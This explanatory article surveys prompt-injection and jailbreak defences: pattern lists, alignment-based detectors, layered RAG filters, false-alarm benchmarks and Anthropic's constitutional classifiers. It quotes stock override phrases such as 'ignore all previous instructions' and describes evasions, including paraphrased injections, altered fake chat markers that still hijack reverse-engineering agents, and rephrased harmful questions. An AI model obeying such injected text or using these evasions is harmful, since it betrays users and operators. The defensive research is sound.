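Munirathinam attributes the result to the wording of the attacks, most of which are paraphrases. The same rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. Most of those attacks contain direct orders to override instructions.

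### Aligning a message with known attacks

Making the matching less strict is one way to catch more paraphrases without training a model. Munirathinam borrowed a method that biologists use to compare proteins that have changed over time. The Smith–Waterman algorithm, published in 1981, finds the most similar stretches of two sequences even if parts have been replaced, added or lost. Biologists combine it with a table that penalises common substitutions less than rare ones.

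Munirathinam's detector compares each message word by word with 187 known attack phrases, using 15 groups of words with similar meanings. A pair of identical words adds 3 points to the score, and a pair from the same group adds 2. An unrelated pair or an unpaired word subtracts 1.

Take the stored phrase "ignore all previous instructions" and the message "Please disregard all those previous directives". If the groups pair "disregard" with "ignore" and "directives" with "instructions", the best alignment is:

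| Stored phrase | Message | Points |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | disregard | +2 |
| all | all | +3 |
| (no partner) | those | −1 |
| previous | previous | +3 |
| instructions | directives | +2 |
| | **Total** | **9** |

"Please" doesn't lower the score because the alignment is local, so it can begin and end anywhere in the message. To find the alignment, the program fills in a table like the one for edit distance, but keeps the largest value for each cell instead of the smallest. It also replaces negative values with zero, so unrelated words at the start of a message can't lower the score of a later match.

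An exact copy of the stored phrase would score 12 points. The detector normalises the score and reports an attack if the result is above 0.6. Munirathinam doesn't say what he divides by, but if it is the score of an exact copy, this message gets 9/12, or 0.75, which the detector would report.

A regex could also match this message if whoever wrote it anticipated both synonyms and an extra word. The advantage of alignment is that each group of similar words applies to all 187 phrases, and an unexpected word lowers the score slightly instead of preventing a match.

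With this detector added, prompt-shield caught 14 of deepset's 60 attacks instead of one, for a recall of 23% and an F1 of 0.378. It still raised no false alarms on deepset's harmless messages, but its false alarms on another set rose from 3 to 13 out of 339.

The tool still missed 46 of the 60 attacks. Alignment depends on word order and predefined groups, so it detects close variations of a known phrase better than new sentences with the same purpose. Munirathinam also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat this detector when it is used alone.

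He then tested the rules together with the alignment detector and a detector for sudden changes in writing style. He generated 50 business documents from templates and hid reworded injections in 30 of them. The combination caught 22. It found all 18 attacks that tried to steal data, misuse tools or give the model a new role, six of each type. But it caught only three of the six that tried to override instructions and one of the six that asked for the system prompt.

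These figures are rough because there were only six attacks per type. Override attacks had been among the easiest to catch in their standard wording, but half of them got through when written like ordinary office prose.

### A change of notation that left the attack working

Munirathinam's tests don't show whether the attacks that got past the rules would have fooled a model. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) checked both whether one kind of attack got past rules and whether it fooled a model.

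One study examined AI agents that help analysts work out what an unknown program does. The agent runs a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like readable source code, and a language model explains the result. An attacker can hide text in the program that imitates the special markers between messages and includes another program's code. If the model treats this text as a real tool result, it describes the wrong program.

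Crawford and McClure made 20 such files. Their filter is a regex that matches text inside the kind of brackets the markers use. Such text rarely occurs by chance in the C programs they studied, so the rule raises few false alarms and the system can stop at the first match.

They then changed the notation of the imitation markers slightly and left the rest of the attack alone. The regex flagged none of the 20 changed files, but many of them still fooled the models:

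| Model | Original files that worked | Changed files that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| OSS-120B | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Changing the notation made the attack less effective, as typos did for the altered prompts of 2023. But the filter would block attacks in the original notation, which matches the rule. The changed version got past the filter every time and succeeded against Qwen3-8B 40% of the time.

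The original markers come from a format that Qwen3-8B uses, so its software may treat each one as a single special token. OSS-120B uses the gpt-oss format and already processed them as ordinary text. Crawford and McClure suggest that this is why OSS-120B lost less when the notation changed, though a difference of three files could also be chance.

These results suggest that a model can also act on a rough imitation of a special marker, which weakens the case for matching markers by their exact spelling. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

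The regex also had 60% recall and perfect precision on a separate test set. The published accuracy figures imply that this set had 41 texts, only five of them malicious, so the regex probably caught three of the five. Crawford and McClure consider the rule a necessary but insufficient first check.

### Rules as one part of a layered defence

Operators often run rules alongside other defences, where modest recall could still be useful. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested such a combination for customer-support chatbots that look up documents before answering.

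The first layer checks the user's message with a library of regexes and keyword rules, then with a small trained classifier. The second layer labels each piece of text by source, tells the model which sources to obey, and scans retrieved documents with a shorter list of rules. The third checks the model's answer. Averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the attack success rate was:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
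|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| First layer only | 44.2% |
| Second layer only | 51.8% |
| Third layer only | 38.6% |
| All three | 11.3% |

The first layer has no access to retrieved documents, so its reduction of 27.2 points must come from the attacks that users typed themselves. These made up 184 of the 284 attacks in the test, so their success rate must have fallen by about 42 points.

Ahmed and colleagues always ran the rules and the classifier together, so it is unknown how much of this came from the rules. They timed the two separately, with a median of 2.1 milliseconds for the rules and 18.4 for the classifier. An operator deciding whether the classifier is worth using would therefore know how much time it takes but not how much it helps.

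The classifier may account for most of the detections. The researchers say that 1,440 of their 2,240 attacks were paraphrases written by GPT-4o and checked by people, and rules for standard phrases would probably miss many of these. The counts are not entirely reliable, though, because a table in the same paper gives a total of 2,840 attacks.

Thirty-two attacks got through all three layers. In 12 of them, a new phrasing avoided both the rules and the classifier. In another eight, a retrieved document contained an implicit instruction, such as a bracketed remark suggesting a different style of answer. The document scanner missed these because it looks for explicit orders.

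Results for other layered systems also don't show what the regexes catch alone. One such system, described in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), combines regexes with a measure of similarity to known injections.

### Why the scores differ so much

The same 26 detectors caught 97.8% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject and 1.7% of those in deepset's test. Much of that gap comes from how the benchmarks' creators chose their attacks.

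A benchmark's overall score is an average weighted by how common each type of attack is. In Open-Prompt-Injection, two of the five templates contain an override order. The rules detect 100% of attacks using those two templates and 40% of the rest, so the total is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%. If only one template in five had contained the order, the same rules would have scored 52%. Half of InjecAgent's attacks have an added override order, and without that half, the score falls from 85.2% to 70.4%. Neither benchmark's mix of attacks is an estimate of what a particular chatbot will receive.

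Some benchmarks also include requests that an injection filter isn't meant to catch. For example, Garak includes 512 requests for toxic translations, and excluding them raises the Garak score from 55.2% to 60.4%. The rules also caught only a quarter of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Users can make such requests directly, without an injection.

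The age of the attacks also affects the results. HiddenLayer, a security company, writes in its post *evaluating prompt injection datasets* that public datasets go out of date quickly as defenders train against them, and that many contain too many weak variants of DAN. A pattern list isn't trained, but it still benefits from old attacks because its author has usually read the same famous prompts that end up in the datasets. Testing on a benchmark that the author didn't use to write the rules doesn't fully solve the problem, because "ignore previous instructions" appears in nearly every list and in many benchmarks.

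Training on part of a benchmark can inflate a detector's score on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared two ways of testing trained detectors on 18 datasets. The usual method trains on part of each dataset and tests on the rest, while the stricter method tests on a dataset kept entirely out of training. The detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank attacks above harmless messages, was 8.4 points higher under the usual method.

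A detection tool can score highest on its developer's own test set. Prompt-shield's project page reports an F1 of 96.0% on the developer's set of recent attacks, ahead of four trained detectors. The page describes the set as 54 attacks and 15 harmless messages, but no whole number out of 54 gives the reported detection rate of 92.3%. Thirty-six out of 39 gives both that rate and the reported F1, so the set probably has 39 attacks and 54 messages in total. On deepset's attacks, which other people collected, the tool's F1 was 53.7% even with its trained classifier switched on.

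## False alarms on harmless text

The benchmarks above consist mostly or entirely of attacks. A real service receives mostly harmless messages, and some of them contain the same words.

### Honest uses of attack words

A regex matches the same words whether someone is giving an order or quoting one. A student might ask what "ignore previous instructions" means. A novelist might have a character tell a robot that it is now in developer mode, and a programmer might paste in the message that broke their chatbot and ask for help. OpenRouter cites security testing as one legitimate subject that can set off its filter.

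Bug reports often list the user's set-up one item per line, and a line such as "System: Windows 11" matches OpenRouter's rule against imitation system labels.

Some products, now including ChatGPT, have a real developer mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* describes a beta feature that lets users connect their own servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls it "powerful but dangerous" because a connected tool can change or destroy data. Users turn it on in the settings, and OpenAI describes it as a way to connect tools, not to lift the model's rules, so it has little in common with the fake mode of 2023.

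According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, users of the current plugins page can now add a server without first turning on developer mode. People following older instructions may well ask a support assistant where the developer mode setting is.

Suppose a customer asks, "How do I activate developer mode in ChatGPT?" The published lists treat this question differently:

| List | What it looks for | Result |
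|---|---|---|
| OWASP's regexes | "You are now in developer mode", with or without "in" | No match |
| OWASP's scoring step | Three points; "developer mode" is worth two | Passes |
| OpenRouter | "Enter" or "activate", then the name of a mode | Match |
| Zeph | "Developer mode" anywhere | Match |

Small changes to the message alter these results. If the customer writes "turn on" instead of "activate", OpenRouter's rule no longer matches. If they mention that their admin told them to do it, OWASP's scoring step adds a third point and holds the message for review. Mentioning an admin is quite natural, since OpenAI lets admins of business accounts decide who can connect a server.

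The assistant's reply can also cause a false alarm. OpenAI explains that a button appears only "if you are in Developer mode", which lacks only the word "now" from the phrase in OWASP's rule. If a support assistant wrote "You are now in developer mode, so the button should appear", its answer would match that rule and OpenRouter's copy of it. OpenRouter scans the model's earlier answers by default, so if blocking is on, the customer's next message would return an error, even if it said only "Thanks".

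### NotInject

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, to measure how often detectors wrongly flag such prompts.

They began with a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless prompts, and ranked the words in each by frequency. Each word's score was the difference between its two ranks:

score = rank among harmless prompts − rank among attacks.

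If "ignore" were the 2,000th most common word in the harmless prompts and the 50th in the attacks, it would score 1,950. Words with high scores are therefore much more typical of attacks than of harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words from the list, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, leaving 113 trigger words.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. It also checked the prompts for accidental injections, and people reviewed them. The finished set has 126 everyday questions, 87 technical ones, 84 multilingual ones and 42 creative requests.

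Li and Liu tested several trained detectors, along with general language models that they asked to spot injections. They reported the share of harmless prompts that each one let through. The table turns those figures into false positive rates and adds recall on attacks from two other benchmarks:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
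| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu think the detectors learned to link certain words directly to attacks. When a user asked whether they could ignore a warning in their code, ProtectAIv2 gave "ignore" far more weight than the other words and flagged the question. It flagged NotInject prompts three times as often as other harmless prompts, which fits this explanation well.

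Trigger words don't fully explain the false alarms from the three detectors at the top of the table, because those detectors also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it missed more than 70% of the attacks. A good NotInject score therefore means little without the detector's recall, since a filter that never flagged anything would score perfectly.

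### Training away the shortcut

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After training it, they tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token it flagged showed a bias in the detector. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

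After training on new prompts, InjecGuard flagged 12.7% of NotInject prompts, down from 35.7%, and its recall rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The drop in flagged prompts probably overstates the method's benefit, because Li and Liu used the same model and instructions to write both the new training prompts and NotInject. On difficult harmless prompts from another benchmark, the false positive rate fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

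The detector now has a different name. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, published the work at a computational linguistics conference, ACL.

Some newer guard models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two of them, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The extra trigger words may not fully explain the increase, because the prompts with three are also more often technical (41 of the 113, compared with 16 of those with one).

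### How rules do on the same prompts

Munirathinam's alignment detector, which accepts synonyms, raised prompt-shield's false alarms on the NotInject set from 3 to 13 (0.9% to 3.8%).

The rules did much better than most of the trained detectors, partly because Li and Liu built NotInject around single suspicious words, whereas most rules require a phrase. "Can I ignore this warning?" contains "ignore" but not "ignore previous instructions". NotInject is deliberately hard, but more so for a classifier that has learned to distrust single words than for a pattern list. Security lessons that quoted whole attacks would be a tougher test of the rules.

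Accepting synonyms removes some of that advantage. In one of Munirathinam's examples of a false alarm, a user asks to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration. The detector treats "show" and "reveal" as similar, so it mistakes this for a request to reveal the model's own instructions. He plans to reduce the similarity it assigns to the two words and raise its threshold from 0.60 to 0.63.

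The false positive rate also varied a great deal with the kind of harmless text:

| Harmless text | Number | Flagged by the rules | Flagged with the alignment detector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset's messages | 56 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| NotInject | 339 | 3 (0.9%) | 13 (3.8%) |
| AgentDojo's tasks for AI agents | 97 | 11 (11.3%) | 14 (14.4%) |
| AgentHarm's harmless tasks | 176 | 56 (31.8%) | 56 (31.8%) |

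On AgentHarm, the rules flagged a larger share of the harmless tasks than of the harmful ones (31.8% against 25%). Munirathinam attributes this to rules that match an action verb followed by an administrative noun, since many legitimate requests to an agent take the same form. Requests to an agent that manages accounts or files could therefore easily cause more false alarms than NotInject, although ordinary chat should cause fewer.

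### Why most alarms can be false

As the invented filter test showed, precision falls when attacks are rare. Let p be the share of messages that are attacks, r the filter's recall and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack and that the filter has a recall of 60%, close to the 63% that prompt-shield's rules achieved across its three attack benchmarks. In 100,000 messages, the two false positive rates from NotInject would have these results:

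| | f = 0.9% | f = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms, of 99,900 harmless messages | 899 | 3,796 |
| Flagged messages that are attacks | 6.3% | 1.6% |

Better recall would barely change this. If the filter caught all 100 attacks, its precision would still be 10% at the lower false positive rate and 2.6% at the higher one. At 60% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.06%, or six in every 10,000 harmless messages, for half of the alarms to be genuine.

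Ordinary traffic might come close to that. If one harmless message in 20 resembled a NotInject prompt and the others never matched a rule, the overall false positive rate would be 0.045%. The filter would raise about 45 false alarms along with its 60 correct alarms, a precision of 57%. The one in 20 is a guess, and an operator would need to measure the actual share in real messages.

The 0.9% is also a rough estimate because it depends on only three prompts. Even if NotInject were a random sample of a larger population, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.6%. Over that range, the precision in this example would fall from about 23% to about 2%.

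### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search that used attack phrases to look for injections in a huge amount of ordinary web text. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses, using about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

They collected attack phrases from research papers, industry reports and blog posts, then swapped in other verbs, targets and identities, which gave them 3,963 phrases. Searching for these one by one would have taken too long, so they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines all the phrases into a single tree where phrases that begin alike share a branch. If a partial match fails, the program continues from the longest ending of the text it has just read that could begin another phrase. This way, it reads each page only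 once, however many phrases are in the tree.

The search found 27,860 matches. To check them, the researchers extracted the surrounding text and grouped matches with the same wording and position. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn which kinds of harmless match recurred, such as tutorials, documentation and code examples. They then gave similar matches the same label, opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed the remaining matches individually. They counted a match as an injection if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not if the page only quoted or explained one.

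By this test, 12,075 of the matches (43%) were real injections and the other 57% were false alarms. The false alarms were spread over more sites, since only 285 of the 999 sites with a match had an injection.

The 43% figure overstates how accurate the search is on ordinary text. The researchers automatically counted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends before a page, as a real injection because attack phrases have no normal use there. Excluding the 5,408 injections in headers, only about 30% of the matches were real. Adding results from two search engines for internet servers raised the totals to 31,206 matches and 15,387 injections, but most of the extra injections were also in headers, so they aren't much help in judging false alarms on ordinary text.

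About 10,700 pages in the archive matched a phrase but had no confirmed injection, or roughly nine false alarms per million pages. NotInject's 0.9% rate equals 9,000 per million. The phrase lists are different and web pages aren't chat messages, but a gap this large supports the view that ordinary text causes far fewer false alarms than NotInject. Precision was still below half because pages with real injections were about as rare, at roughly eight per million.

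A real injection may not be malicious. Roughly 4,100 of the confirmed injections were objections to the use of a site's data or personal information, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. A filter that removes such text may delete a publisher's objection to scraping.

The search also doesn't show how many injections there are in total. Khodayari and colleagues point out that it could miss injections in other languages, disguised or implicit instructions, new wording and text inside images. It also had little access to pages behind a login, and a site could show an injection only to AI agents.

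The researchers found that 99% of the injections in the collection tried directly to replace the model's task, and they advise defenders to look for such wording first. But they had searched for phrases of that kind, so the collection was unlikely to include injections written as ordinary requests, and the 99% figure may not hold for attacks in general.

### What it costs to reduce false alarms

During the flag-only trial that OpenRouter recommends, every attack the list could have stopped reaches the model. In the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 0.9%, that is 60 attacks in 100,000 messages, and someone would have to read 959 flagged messages to find them.

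A trial of this kind measures precision but not recall, because the log of matches doesn't contain the attacks that the list missed. Reviewers would have to read unflagged messages to find those. If 40 of about 99,000 unflagged messages were attacks, reviewers would read roughly 2,500 messages for each attack they found. An operator will more likely estimate recall from a benchmark and accept that the estimate may be poor.

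The delay matters more when a missed attack can do more harm. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages that contained injections, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). For a tool that only writes summaries, letting injections through for a few weeks may do less harm than blocking useful pages, but this is less likely to be true for an agent that can spend money.

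After the trial, the operator can add harmless phrases to an allowlist, which the filter ignores. A company that answers questions about ChatGPT could exempt "activate developer mode". Its customers' questions would then get through, but so would a jailbreak that contained no other phrase on the pattern list.

The exemption should cover only the matching phrase, so that the other rules still check the rest of the message. If one approved phrase exempted the entire message, an attacker could add it to any prompt. Exempting only a customer's complete question is safer still, but the next customer's wording won't be on the list. An allowlist misses paraphrases just as a blocklist does, so honest users who word a harmless question differently can still be blocked.

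The operator can also make the rules narrower. OWASP's narrow developer-mode rule lets the ChatGPT question through, but it also misses the 2023 wording.

Based on Munirathinam's results, switching off the alignment detector would prevent ten of the 13 false alarms on NotInject, but the tool would then miss 13 of the 14 attacks it caught in deepset's test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, even a small rise in the false positive rate adds many more false alarms than caught attacks.

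Trained detectors face the same trade-off. Li and Liu call their training method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but its effect depended on how many harmless prompts they added:

| Harmless prompts added | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

They chose 1,000 because it gave the best equally weighted average over attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. A service where attacks are rare might reasonably prefer the version with 2,000, which missed more attacks but raised far fewer false alarms on NotInject.

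## Classifiers trained on reworded attacks

A trained classifier learns from examples and scores new text by how much it resembles them, so developers don't have to write a rule for every phrase. Li and Liu reduced their detector's false alarms by adding harmless examples to its training data. Developers can also add attacks, including one attack reworded hundreds of ways. Real examples of a new jailbreak are scarce at first, so developers have a language model write most of the attack examples.

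### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer who had seen one example of a new jailbreak could quickly block others like it. For each of six jailbreak strategies from earlier research, they gave a language model a successful prompt and asked it to summarise how the prompt worked, then write another in the same style for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts per strategy.

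The researchers used the variants and harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of messages people had sent to ChatGPT, to build five defences. For one defence, a pattern list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write a regex for every example and variant, and a program checked each result. If a regex missed its target, matched a harmless message or ran too slowly, the model revised it, making up to five attempts in all. For another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a Meta language model that screens messages before the main model receives them, on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless messages.

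They then tested the defences on new prompts that used the same six strategies and on altered versions of those strategies that were absent from the observed examples. With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the familiar strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones, averaged over three models of the time, including GPT-4o.

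The regexes also cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the familiar strategies. Many of those prompts presumably shared a template, so a regex written for one could match others. But the regexes lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the strategies changed.

The classifier did much better with varied training examples. When the researchers trained it only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated until the training set was as large as before, the ASR over both sets of tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the training set contained the variants. More variants helped the regexes less, roughly halving their ASR.

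Some variants were poor. One was meant to be a request for a bomb but became a request for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. A classifier trained to treat such a request as an attack may start blocking harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. However, they took the harmless training and test messages from the same collection, whose creators had already filtered out inappropriate content. The result is therefore little evidence of how the classifier handles harmless messages full of trigger words, such as those in NotInject.

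The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful jailbreak. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise one after the model had answered. They point out that this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

The models and attacks are now old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it used the same examples to build the regexes and train the classifier.

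### Starting from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a description of what to block instead of from observed attacks. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that lists permitted and restricted subjects. For example, the rules permit explaining school chemistry but not scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

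The examples come from several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests on each subject in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software varies the text by translating it, paraphrasing it, placing it inside known jailbreaks, or combining several of these changes.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless messages and answers, to keep false alarms down.

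The resulting classifiers respond mainly to what a message is about. If a student pasted a developer-mode prompt around a chemistry homework question, a pattern list might block it for the wording. The classifiers should be much less likely to block it, since the homework is a permitted subject.

One classifier reads the user's message and another reads the model's answer. The second gives a new score after every token, because a chat assistant shows its answer while writing it. It learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training adds up its errors over every possible stopping point, so a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at the end gets a worse score than one that recognises it early. In use, the answer stops as soon as

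P(complete answer is harmful, given the tokens so far) > threshold.

This works only if the rest of the software stops the answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In one test, a participant seemed to have defeated the whole system, but the cause was a software flaw that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

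None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. No report had fully detailed answers to more than five.

In the best reports, participants mostly either rephrased a harmful question so that it looked innocent or made the model write very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people were mainly exploiting the grading, not the classifiers. That seems fair for the long answers but less convincing for the rephrased questions, because the classifiers let them through and the answers contained much of the information on the grader's list. Participants also tried well-known templates such as DAN, but the most successful attacks did not include established universal jailbreaks.

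The prototype was far too strict for public use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version focused on chemical weapons, the researchers permitted many more subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

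The thousands of hours of attacks were directed at an earlier system, while the 0.38-point figure comes from a later version. That version was tested against automated attacks instead, including some of types absent from its training, and the attack success rate in those tests fell from 86% to below 5%.

A sample of the human attacks gives a very different picture:

| Defence | Share of sampled attacks that succeeded |
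|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these attacks failed even on a model that refused nothing. The researchers suspect that participants changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, and so no longer got the information they wanted. For the automated test, the researchers first discarded prompts that failed on an unrestricted model, which helps explain why the success rate without classifiers was as high as 86%.

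The classifiers generally improved with more training data and, as in the work of Peng and colleagues, with more ways of varying the text. Larger classifiers also did better but cost more to run.

### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a year later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had found new weaknesses in the older design. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful when read with the question, so they built an "exchange classifier" that reads both.

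Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four weaknesses, so finding only two could be luck. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

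The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the older design. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the large one for a final decision. The small classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

The arithmetic is simple. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one a third of a unit, the average cost is

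1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so most of the money still goes on checking ordinary conversations. The researchers reduced this cost with a linear probe, which uses numbers called activations that the main model has already computed while writing. The probe calculates

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't condemn a whole answer. In the final system, the probe screens everything, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier checks whatever it flags.

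A probe needs access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

The final system used over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and about 27 times less than the older design (40 / 1.5). In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, just below the 0.06% needed in the earlier example for half of the alarms to be genuine. But real requests for help with such weapons are probably much rarer than the one in 1,000 assumed there, so many of the alarms may well be false.

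In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues had the same result with their earlier two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who is looking and for how long.

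### Results on 2026 models

Claude Fable 5 also has separate classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, compared the model with three other leading systems in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026). The testers tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations on each model, drawn from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques.

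| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The results show that publicly known techniques still work on some leading models. Because the test measured each system as a whole, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from classifiers rather than the models' own refusals.

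Trained safeguards have also failed in studies where attackers adapted to the defence or requests were rewritten in an unusual style. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found in tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Detectors for prompt injection

A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects is little help against most prompt injections. For example, a planted review that sends a bookshop's customers to a competitor doesn't mention weapons, and all of its wording might be acceptable elsewhere.

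Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. That makes it the closest trained equivalent of a pattern list. Its predecessor, PromptGuard, flagged nearly every harmless prompt in NotInject, and Meta designed the second version partly to reduce false alarms.

DataSentinel, a detector from academic researchers, tests how a piece of text affects a model. It gives a separate language model a secret code and an instruction to repeat the code and ignore the text that follows. If the text is normal, such as a book review, the model should repeat the code. If the text contains an instruction and the model follows that instead, the code will be missing from its answer and the detector reports an injection. The researchers trained this model to follow instructions in the text easily, including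 ones that a better-protected model might resist.

Many of these filters are language models, so an injection can work on them too. Peng and colleagues found that instructions inside a message could influence how Llama Guard 2 judged it. This is one reason to keep some fixed rules alongside a classifier.

An operator also gains far more from a good detector when the model behind it is easy to compromise. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, up to 15 injection attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

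### Combining a list with a classifier

An operator can block a message if either filter objects, or only if both do. Suppose that a pattern list has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.9%, as in the earlier example, and that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results for 100,000 messages with 100 attacks would be:

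| Rule for blocking | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 60 | 899 |
| Classifier alone | 80 | 1,998 |
| Either one matches | 92 | 2,879 |
| Both match | 48 | 18 |

Blocking a prompt when either detector flags it lets through 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of attacks. Blocking only when both flag it catches 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.009 × 0.02, or 0.018%.

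Real filters are unlikely to be independent. An unusual rewording may get past both, and a security lesson that quotes an attack may set off both. In the worst case for the "either" rule, the list catches only attacks that the classifier also catches, so the total stays at 80 and the list adds only false alarms.

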